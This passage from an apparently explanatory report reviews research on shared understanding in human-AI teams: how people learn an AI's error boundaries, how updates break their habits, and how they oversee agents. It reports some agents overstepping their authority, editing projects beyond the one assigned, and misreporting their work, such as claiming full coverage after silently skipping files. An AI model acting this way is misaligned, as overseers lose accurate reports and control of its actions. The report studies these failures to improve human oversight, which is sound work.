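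Questionnaires are the easiest method to use, and they come in two kinds. One is a quiz with right answers, like the ten questions. The other asks people to rate statements such as "we have the same understanding of the task". *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) combines existing items of the second kind into one instrument. It measures perceived agreement, which earlier research has linked to team performance, but Ana and Ben would both sincerely give themselves high ratings on the number of clinics. Later sections cover two specialised kinds of quiz, code-comprehension tests and checks on handover reports.

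Researchers can also analyse what team members say to each other, without interrupting their work, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz did to find their four kinds of discrepancy. Labelling every message used to take many hours, but language models have made it much faster. Chen and colleagues had three people label 180 actions according to whether each one proposed, acknowledged or repaired something, and then had GPT-5.5 label the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with people was 0.76, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.81.

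Transcripts leave out whatever nobody says, and people can use similar words without sharing an understanding. Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024), in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle and a voice assistant that was either helpful or misleading. People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object if the assistant had mentioned it. They also picked up the misleading assistant's words for side matters, although they recognised that it was unhelpful and didn't trust it. If Ana and Ben both start writing "attendance failure" because the agent does, a count of shared vocabulary will go up even if neither of them has learned anything.

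### Inferring beliefs from actions

The last method looks at what people do and infers the beliefs that would best explain it. Seo and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for heart-surgery teams, who can't stop to fill in a form, and tried it on simulated operations. In Ana's case, an observer might notice that she never opened the list of clinics after the date conversion and infer that she thought the conversion had worked. The inference could easily be wrong, since she may have been busy or tired.

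The ALMANAC dataset gives some idea of how much people's actions reveal about their thinking. Chen and colleagues recruited 25 pairs of people, with no AI teammate. In each pair, the guide had a map with a route on it, and the follower had only the landmarks and had to draw the route from the guide's typed messages. Afterwards, each person reviewed their own actions and chose labels for what they had thought the team's goal was, what they had thought their partner intended, and what they themselves had been doing. This produced 2,987 labelled actions. The researchers then gave six language models the history up to a given point, including the person's earlier labels, and had them predict the next labels.

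For followers, the four models with no special training on the data predicted the team goal correctly in 64% to 75% of cases, the partner's intent in 67% to 76%, and the person's own reasoning in 52% to 60%. A model could have done nearly as well on partner's intent by always giving the most common label, which people in both roles together chose about 65% of the time in the test sessions. For guides, none of the six models, including the two that the researchers had trained on other sessions, predicted the person's own reasoning correctly in more than 33% of cases.

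Ana is more like a guide than a follower. She knows the purpose of the work, and much of her reasoning doesn't appear in what she types. This is a reason to ask directors about their reasoning directly, though the labels they give may be rationalisations made in hindsight.

In 13 of the 25 sessions, the guide could watch the follower draw. Those pairs reported being more closely aligned throughout the task, but their drawings were no more accurate. On average, 65% of the squares they drew were on the route, compared with 67% for pairs whose guide couldn't see the drawing. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a real difference in accuracy. Still, a team that measures only how aligned people feel may overestimate how much a shared screen has helped.

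### Do teams that think alike perform better?

In human teams, members with more similar mental models tend to perform modestly better. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues had 56 two-student teams fly missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. The students rated how concepts were related, separately for the task and for the team, and a network program compared teammates' ratings. Teams with more similar models of either kind worked together better and performed better. Statistically, teamwork accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance, which fits the theory that shared models help people coordinate.

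The correlations were probably small. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list one study of 56 teams that used a network program, and report correlations of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. The number of teams and the method match, so this is very likely the same experiment.

Their meta-analysis of 23 studies gives a better estimate. Across 19 samples with 1,363 teams, the average correlation between similarity and performance was 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for imprecise measurement. At 0.33, similarity accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance between teams. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 61% of teams with above-average similarity would also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no link.

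The relation with teamwork was weaker and much less consistent, at 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero. It also depended on how researchers had measured similarity:

| How researchers measured similarity | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of pairs of concepts | 0.27 (6 samples) | 0.23 (9 samples) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3 samples) | 0.31 (6 samples) |
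| Questionnaires or rating scales | −0.05 (5 samples) | 0.39 (6 samples) |
| Content analysis of people's own descriptions | One small study | 0.56 (2 samples) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that a measure must capture how people's knowledge is organised to predict how they work together, but that any of the methods will predict performance. They advise against reading much into particular rows, some of which depend on very few teams (the 0.56 comes from 47 teams). For a working team the table is mildly encouraging, because the easier methods predicted performance at least as well as the laborious ones.

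None of this shows that making a team's models more similar will improve its work. Mathieu and colleagues related the students' models to later performance, which helps show which came first, but able or motivated pairs might both form similar models and fly well. Working together probably also shapes the models. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's wider analysis of 65 studies, describes a loop in which working together shapes what members know, which then guides how they work. They found that a team's knowledge, including members' knowledge of who knows what, still helped predict performance after they controlled for teamwork and motivation. Shared knowledge is therefore less likely to be just a by-product of a good atmosphere, but the finding is still a correlation. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023)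 examined 107 studies and found that the strength of this correlation varies with a team's composition, so the average may not apply to a team of three people and an agent.

The 23 studies also leave out accuracy, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus excluded research that compared members only with an expert. Their 0.33 therefore applies to Ana and Ben's 70% and not to their 65%. Evidence on accuracy is more limited. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites Lim and Klein's field study of 71 military combat teams, in which both similarity and accuracy were associated with better performance, but also a study from 2000 that found only a marginal effect of accuracy. These findings are a poor reason to conclude that accuracy matters less. In most of these teams people saw the situation for themselves, so a belief that everyone held was probably roughly right, whereas Ben gets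 nearly all his beliefs from one report.

### When a teammate is an AI

In 2022, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reported that no study had yet measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. One reason it gave was that an AI can't easily sit an interview or fill in a rating scale. A current agent will answer the ten questions in seconds, but its answers are hard to interpret because they depend on which files Ben attaches. A new session given only the report will probably answer that late cancellations don't count, while one given the code will probably answer that they do.

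The same review's point about AIs with fixed behaviour has held up better. People can't negotiate a common view with such an AI, so the measure should be whether they know what it does. If Ana's agent always carries on after a failed conversion, the measure should be whether she expects it to, not how similar her understanding is to the agent's.

Beau Schelble and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compared mixed teams with all-human ones. In *Let's Think Together!*, three-person teams allocated scarce resources under time pressure in a simulated city emergency. The teams had zero, one or two AI members. Understanding developed in much the same step-by-step way in all of them, and communication sped it up. But people in the mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that their team had less shared understanding. Measured similarity in understanding was inconsistent across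 the mixed teams, so an average would be a poor guide to any one of them. Two easy practices, talking about actions and stating shared goals explicitly, were especially useful in mixed teams.

*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023, Georgia Tech) reports experiments in which one person worked with an AI decision aid. Walsh varied how correct the model of the task was and how complete each side's model of the other was. Shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. A two-way team model improved performance, while a one-way model, in which only the person or only the AI had to adapt to the other, helped in some respects and hurt in others. Because Walsh set the models instead of only observing them, the experiments provide better causal evidence than the studies of human teams. They tested single decisions, though, so the results may not apply to an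 agent that makes 60 choices in an afternoon.

A third experiment, reported in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), examined how a person and an AI first reach an understanding. It used a puzzle adapted from research on human pairs. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and types instructions to a worker, who has to build the pattern from 24 pieces, many of them alike. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four real ones with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In half the sessions, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress.

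The researchers counted exact matches, words and turns, tracked how each side referred to the pieces, and labelled each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance. Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the work. They didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, although the same pieces recurred.

Human pairs who can't see each other's work usually talk more to make up for it. The human-AI pairs without a shared view didn't, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less than pairs with one. The AI's behavior in the logs may explain why. When one person asked whether a move was right, the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person told the AI to rotate a piece, then had to tell it again after it placed the same piece in the next puzzle. The AI was GPT-4.1, an old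 model, and the researchers stress that others may behave differently.

Their results also show that measures of communication can be misleading. Human pairs need fewer words as they build common ground, so researchers often take a falling word count as a good sign. When GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the board, its word count fell too, but apparently because it was doing less to check understanding. The two sides' language also converged, but because people adopted identifiers for the pieces, such as "ID16", that only the AI had introduced. If Ana's messages to the agent get shorter over the afternoon, the agent might be understanding her better or she might have stopped checking, and she can't tell which from a word count.

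### Does a stored representation count as shared?

Suppose the team writes its rule on late cancellations into a file that every new agent session loads. It would be natural to say the people and the agent now share the rule, but a sceptic would object that the file shows only that the rule is stored.

Some research is open to this objection, including the robotics work that *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* faults. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues gave several simulated robots a common store of knowledge about the task and one another. They reported that teams of robots and a person benefited, but they could show only that the robots shared knowledge with each other. A 2018 study by Hanna and Richards measured people's shared understanding with a virtual teammate only by asking them to rate it. Better performance doesn't show that a team shares an understanding either,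 because a tool can help someone who doesn't know what information it holds.

Defenders fairly reply that nobody can inspect a human mental model directly either. Researchers infer it from what people say and do, and could hold an AI to the same standard. In 2010, Catholijn Jonker and colleagues defined shared mental models by whether two parties give the same answers, a test that applies to both people and machines. But this argument only helps if someone tests both parties, and it doesn't justify counting a file as shared just because it exists. Jonker's definition also leaves out accuracy, so Ana and Ben's matching answers about the 14 clinics would satisfy it whether or not they were right.

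The sceptic is right about the file, then, but Ana could quickly remedy this by making a small set of invented records with three no-shows and five late cancellations. She would ask Ben to write down what he expects the agent to report, then ask a new agent session to count the missed appointments, without mentioning the rule. If the agent answers 3, the rule is stored but has no effect. If it answers 8 and Ben predicted 3, the agent follows a rule that Ben doesn't know about, and he will misread its next report. If both answers are 8, they agree on this rule for this kind of record, and the team's decision about late cancellations confirms that 8 is correct. The invented records would all have ordinary dates, so she would learn nothing from the test about the two missing clinics.

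## Learning when to rely on an AI, and relearning after it changes

Ana's test with invented records covers one rule and one kind of record. She can't write a test for everything an agent might get wrong in 140 steps, so she has to choose which parts of its work to check. Her choice will depend on where she thinks the agent fails.

### Error boundaries

An AI system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea in a study of people taking advice from a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category. People build a mental model of the boundary from limited experience. Where that model is wrong, they accept bad answers or redo good ones.

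Suppose Ana can choose between two agents for converting clinic files. One converts 85 of 100 files correctly and fails on the 15 that put the day before the month. The other gets 90 right, but she can see no pattern in its failures. With the first agent, she can check and fix the 15 day-first files, so all 100 are correct. With the second, she must check all 100 or accept 10 errors. Unless checking takes very little effort, she is better off with the less accurate agent.

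In the experiments, people recruited online played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could instead press "compute", which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so players could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

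Players scored better when one description covered Marvin's failures, such as "red and square", than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They generally scored worse when the objects had more features. In one player's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. The player learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

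Players also learned better when Marvin's errors were more consistent. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the description, even if not on all of them, more and more players made the right choice as the game went on. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the rest, the share choosing correctly stayed near 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting at a 15% failure rate earned only 1 cent on average, so players had little reason to work out when to accept. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, which may have excluded some people who tried and failed to learn.

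### When an update moves the errors

An update can make an AI more accurate and still invalidate what its users have learned. The *compatibility* of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Take an old version that is right on 80 of 100 cases and a new one that is right on 90, with all 10 of its errors among those 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
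| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right (80) | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong (20) | 20 | 0 |

Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. Suppose someone playing for Marvin's stakes knows the old boundary perfectly. She accepts the 80 correct answers, computes the other 20 correctly herself, and earns $3.20. After the update she accepts the same 80, but 10 of them are now wrong, so she earns $1.20. She also gains nothing from the new version's ability to handle the other 20, because she still does those herself. If she relearns the boundary completely, she will earn $3.60.

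If all 10 of an equally accurate update's errors were among the old version's 20, its compatibility would be 100%. She would still earn $3.20 by following her old habits, and she could take her time finding out what had improved.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested updates in three high-stakes domains and found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which improves compatibility but reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to each user, and the benefits varied widely between users. Tailoring makes sense because the basic measure of compatibility counts every case equally. Ten new errors in files that Ana always checks take up some of her time, but ten in files she stopped checking months ago end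 up in the report.

Teams that rent a model from a vendor can't retrain it and may not notice when it changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that just telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures.

### How people revise their expectations

People who use a general-purpose AI for several kinds of work carry their expectations from one kind to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, ten times each. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began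 the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as an error because they had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Some carry-over may be sensible outside the laboratory, but Ana shouldn't infer from an agent's good writing that it reads dates well.

Within a task, people adjusted their confidence in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers' benchmark treats a belief as a record of imaginary past cases. If Ana is 80% confident in the agent and her confidence carries the weight of ten cases, that is 8 successes and 2 failures. One more failure makes it 8 out of 11, or 73%. Someone who adjusts half as far as they should would end up at about 76%. After the agent is updated, Ana's old experience should count for less. If she keeps the 80% but gives it the weight of only two cases, a single failure takes her to 53%.

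The average combines two kinds of trial, as the same team reported in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In 67.3% of trials, the participant's stated belief didn't change at all. In the rest, it moved almost as far as the benchmark. A participant whose belief fell from 80% to 78% may have rounded it and reported 80% again, so the feedback in the unchanged trials wasn't necessarily wasted. Participants were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected.

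Researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026). Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

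The researchers had expected people to be more put off when an AI fails at easy things. They suggest that people may instead respond to how clearly they can see the pattern of failures, and both patterns here were easy to see. People also responded surprisingly little to the failure rate. If the tool keeps failing at the same rate, going from one failure to five lowers the value of a try from 45 cents to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants wrote their own prompts in the bidding stage, so their bids partly reflected confidence in their own prompting.

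Telling people how an AI fails can backfire. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) put 80 people in charge of two AI agents that suggested where to send food and a generator after a storm. Each agent was right half the time. For some participants, the agents summarised the same flood and no-go data in conflicting ways, and half of those participants received an explanation of the inconsistency beforehand.

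The people with the explanation worked faster, opened fewer information sources and reported less effort, but they made worse decisions on average than the people without it. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation created an "illusion of understanding", while the people without it noticed the conflict and became more vigilant. Those with the explanation agreed with the agents more often but were no better at judging when to agree. They did improve significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task compared with 0.6 for the others. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. If Ana tells Ben that the agent has trouble with dates, she should also tell him which files to open.

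### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

Even someone who knows how accurate an AI is can give its advice too much weight. Suppose Ben thinks the odds are 3 to 1 (75%) that a report is right, and asks an AI agent for a second opinion. If the agent has equally strong evidence of its own and agrees, the odds rise to 9 to 1 (90%). If the agent has read only the same report, its agreement adds nothing and Ben should stay at 75%. Treating shared evidence as if it were new is called *correlation neglect*.

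Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of how people use an AI's advice. The model includes how good the person and the AI are, how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, how far the person allows for that overlap, and how much weight the person gives the AI. Taking advice never reduces accuracy for someone who weighs everything correctly, but it can for someone who ignores a large overlap. For that person, a stronger AI can, up to a point, be worse than a very weak one.

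According to the press release for the work, which WebWire carried in November 2026 as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a team will do worse than either member alone when the two share much of their evidence and the person ignores the overlap. The paper's result is narrower. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, already has 90% of the AI's evidence, ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully. By the paper's formulas, an AI that is right less than about 74% of the time lowers that person's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and the team is still more accurate than the AI alone.

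Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and again after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Overlap was small, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. The larger problem was that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Teams using GPT-4o got 85% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88%. In simulations, better-calibrated trust raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with a weaker model, apparently because people could judge the weaker model's reasoning and the simulated rule couldn't.

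Both models are old, and a person and an AI answering quiz questions have little evidence in common. But Ben and an agent reading the same four pages have nearly all their evidence in common, so he would learn more by giving the agent the code and the clinics' files without the report.

### From classifiers to general-purpose agents

Some of these findings should apply to agents. Simple, consistent failures ought to be easier to learn in any system, and an update to an agent can make people's old habits unreliable, as an update to a classifier can. People's tendency to carry expectations from one task to another may matter more with agents, because people give one agent so many different jobs. But Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far findings on conventional algorithms extend to modern AI, and there are specific reasons for doubt.

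Marvin's players accepted or overrode one answer at a time, but Ana's agent made 60 choices in one piece of work, some good and some bad. A score like "right on 80 of 100 cases" has no obvious meaning for her until she divides the work into parts. Marvin's players also found out immediately whether they had chosen well, whereas Ana may never hear about the two missing clinics. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) names feedback on performance as one of three things that drive people's models of an AI, and agents often provide the least feedback. The 13 Microsoft developers whom Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) described further difficulties with teams of agents: errors spreading from one agent to the next, and agents getting stuck in unpredictable loops.

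Agents can also give different results on the same task, which makes compatibility harder to measure. If an agent gets each of 100 tasks right 80% of the time, at random, two runs of the *same* version would have a compatibility of about 80%. A team therefore has to compare two runs of the old version before blaming an update for low compatibility.

We do not yet know whether people can learn an agent's error boundary before the vendor replaces the model, or whether a low compatibility score predicts mistakes in a team like Ana's.

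### Relearning after an update

Suppose the vendor replaces the model over the weekend, so Chen's Monday session runs on a new version. The following procedure combines the findings above with ordinary software testing, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Find out what changed. A new instruction file or tool can alter an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, and the product's name may stay the same. If the vendor allows it, keep one version for the length of a project.
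2. Keep 20 to 30 past tasks with answers that someone has checked. Include some that the old version failed, and plenty that people have stopped checking, because new errors do the most damage there. Remove the old answers from any folder the agent can open, or it may copy them.
3. Before running the tasks, ask each person who relies on the agent to write down which ones the new version will fail. Their wrong guesses show what they need to relearn.
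4. Run each version at least twice and sort the results into the four cells of the compatibility table. If the old version is no longer available, use saved results. Start with the tasks that only the new version fails.
5. Describe the new failures in a sentence that colleagues can apply, such as "skips files with mixed date formats and carries on". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends giving users this kind of account of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. If no short description fits, say so and check more of everything.
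6. Go back to checking work that people had been accepting, and relax one type of task at a time. A version that fails one time in ten will still pass 20 tasks in a row about 12% of the time, so a clean run is only modest evidence.

The test tasks should include some that the new version fails. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports researchers' advice to evaluate an AI and its users together, and to see how people respond when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. If Chen only sees the new version succeed, the team won't find out whether Chen would catch a failure. If a small team doesn't have time for all six steps after every minor update, it should rerun the tasks that nobody checks any more.

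Colleagues also need to know which version produced which work, and one version number for the whole report isn't enough once two people have contributed. A short table at the end would do (the version numbers are invented):

| Part | Agent version | Director and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year's records and code | 4.1 | Ana, 4 June |
| Second year's records and code | 4.2 | Chen, 8 June |
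| Definition of a missed appointment | 4.1, reused in the 4.2 session | Ana, 4 June |

The model version should come from the tool's settings or log, because an agent may misstate which model it is when asked. If the team often changes the instruction file, the entry should name that file too.

If Chen's tests show that version 4.1 skipped files after failed date conversions, Ben can see from the table that the first year's records need to be checked again, including the two clinics that nobody knows are missing. Without the table, he would have to ask Ana which version she used on 4 June, and she may not have known even at the time.

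## Following an AI's work and understanding the result

With Chen's tests, the team would know to watch for skipped files, but Ana had no such warning on 4 June. She had to follow the agent closely enough to notice trouble she hadn't predicted, and then make sure she understood the result before sending it to Ben. These tasks are separate, because a person can watch every step without being able to explain the outcome, or look away for three hours and still work out afterwards what the agent did.

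### Losing track while supervising

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves people with parts they do badly. They have to monitor a process that usually goes well and take over when it doesn't, with less practice than before and a poorer idea of what has been happening. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 by giving people an expert system for a navigation task. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness participants lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought they lost it mainly because they had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

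If Ana had converted the dates herself, the error would have stopped her until she dealt with the two clinics. As a supervisor, she could miss the error and face no consequences until later.

A display can make up for some of this. In a 2023 review, Endsley separates transparency, which keeps people's awareness current while a system works, from explanations, which mostly come afterwards and improve their mental model of the system. The National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, suggests that people may need to know an AI system's status, goals and assignments, the progress of the task, the validity of the underlying data, how confident and capable the system is, and what it will do next. Ana's tool showed her each step and its output, which covers status and progress. She needed to know about the validity of the data, which a line reading "12 of 14 clinics loaded" would have covered.

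The committee also accepts that some systems work too fast, or handle too much data, for people to step in before an error occurs. People can then only switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards. Ana's agent took a step every 77 seconds on average, so she could have followed it, but doing so would have left her little time for other work.

### Before, during and after the run

A person directing an AI can check its work at different points. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their use of agents for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on oversight. Respondents could choose several answers.

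| When | What the director does | Share of 107 | In Ana's session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Sets limits on what the agent may do | 50.5% | "Stop if a file won't convert" would have worked, if she had thought of it |
| During | Interrupts, redirects or stops the agent | 69.2% | She could have seen the warning before anything depended on it |
| Afterwards | Checks the finished result | 52.3% | The report says 14 clinics, so she would have to open the code or its output |

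Less reassuringly, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Some of them presumably also picked an answer from the table.

Joint planning, in which the director and the agent agree on the steps before the run, can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but can't deal with assumptions that arise later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also cites research by He and colleagues in which involving people in the planning didn't give them an appropriate level of trust in the agent. Ana would have approved a plan with the step "convert the dates", and rightly, because the step was sensible and only its execution failed.

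Checking the work during the run takes more attention but catches errors while they are still easy to fix, before they can spread and force a restart. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. This is evidence of preference, and people may not catch more errors this way, but the reasoning about early errors applies to Ana. She could have told the agent to pause after loading the data, after settling what counts as missed, and before writing the report. At the first pause, she could have asked for the number of appointments per clinic. She would have received a table with 14 rows, two of them showing zero, and read it in less than a minute.

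### What to show someone who checks afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once while the agent displayed its actions, screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

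In the second study, participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct, using three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 6 min 31 s |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 6 min 30 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8 min 45 s |

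Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression because it shows that the agent visited the right page, but not whether it read the page properly.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed an error they were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Twelve people are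 too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying in a tool meant for oversight.

The researchers suspect that the ticks were the problem. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In Ana's session, "covers all 14 clinics" would have had a green tick. It would be safer to base the tick on a count of the clinics in the output.

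One participant admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems. Shaw and Nave (2026) call the extreme case *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. It differs from ordinary *cognitive offloading*, such as putting an appointment in a calendar to avoid having to remember it. Ana reasonably offloaded the date conversion, but if she believes the 18% only because the agent produced it, she has also surrendered her judgment of that figure.

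### Waiting for the agent

People directing an AI lose much of their attention during short waits. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, but watching felt like wasted time and the record of its reasoning was hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they had intended.

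The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's work as it goes and lists choices that the user's prompt left open. It can't change the agent's work by itself. Sixteen people made short videos or small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases. Without Sidecar, people left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. With it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. Six participants discovered an unwanted choice while the agent was still running.

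Sidecar also doubled the median rating for mental demand, from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some of its suggestions were about things that participants had deliberately left to the agent. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they may have swapped one partial view of the work for another. Pu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the result better. Five participants said that novelty was part of why they were engaged, and that novelty would wear off over an afternoon like Ana's.

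### Permission requests and quiet failures

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, but people often don't read these requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. According to a figure the paper cites, Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved fifty requests without incident will probably read the next one less closely.

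In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules beforehand. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People writing rules mostly chose "ask", which put the decision off until the run, when people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

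The requests also cover the wrong actions for Ana. Her agent needed permission to read files and run code, and nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was comfortable granting read-only access, but the agent didn't need permission to leave out two clinics. Salerno and colleagues found in their interviews that agents can stay within their permissions and still do something the user never intended. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too.

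Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) study failures of this kind in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and, from samples of them, listed 23 ways an agent can handle a delegated task differently from what its user expects. A language model then searched all the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one of these failures. Agents had overstepped their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. The posts can't show how common such failures are, because people tend to post about memorable ones, and the model missed about a third of the cases that human readers would have labelled.

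Mittal and colleagues also presented the failures as scenarios to 73 experienced users. Participants thought the failures they rated most severe would also be the hardest to notice. They expected a failure to be harder to notice if they had never experienced it. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether participants would have caught the failures. If the participants are right, though, Ana can't assume from an afternoon without alarms that the work went well.

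### Whether directors understand what they have made

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 people who use coding agents, 73.0% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, although 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. A few experiments, all using code, have directly tested how well people understand the finished work.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small programming task alone, solved another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in each person's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know about this test in advance. The study used a *crossover* design, which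 compares each person's results across conditions, so differences in talent matter less.

| | Own code | Code made with AI | Unseen code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

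People were 20% faster with their own code than with code they had made with AI. They missed 11.5% of the errors in their own code and 20% in the AI-assisted code. They still understood the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, so prompting and checking had taught them something.

*Cognitive debt* is the gap between how well a person or team understands a system and how well they need to understand it for their work. In this experiment, the debt added little time, but it led people who used AI to miss errors. Writing the code took 24 minutes 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI, so people who used AI were still almost ten minutes ahead after the search for errors.

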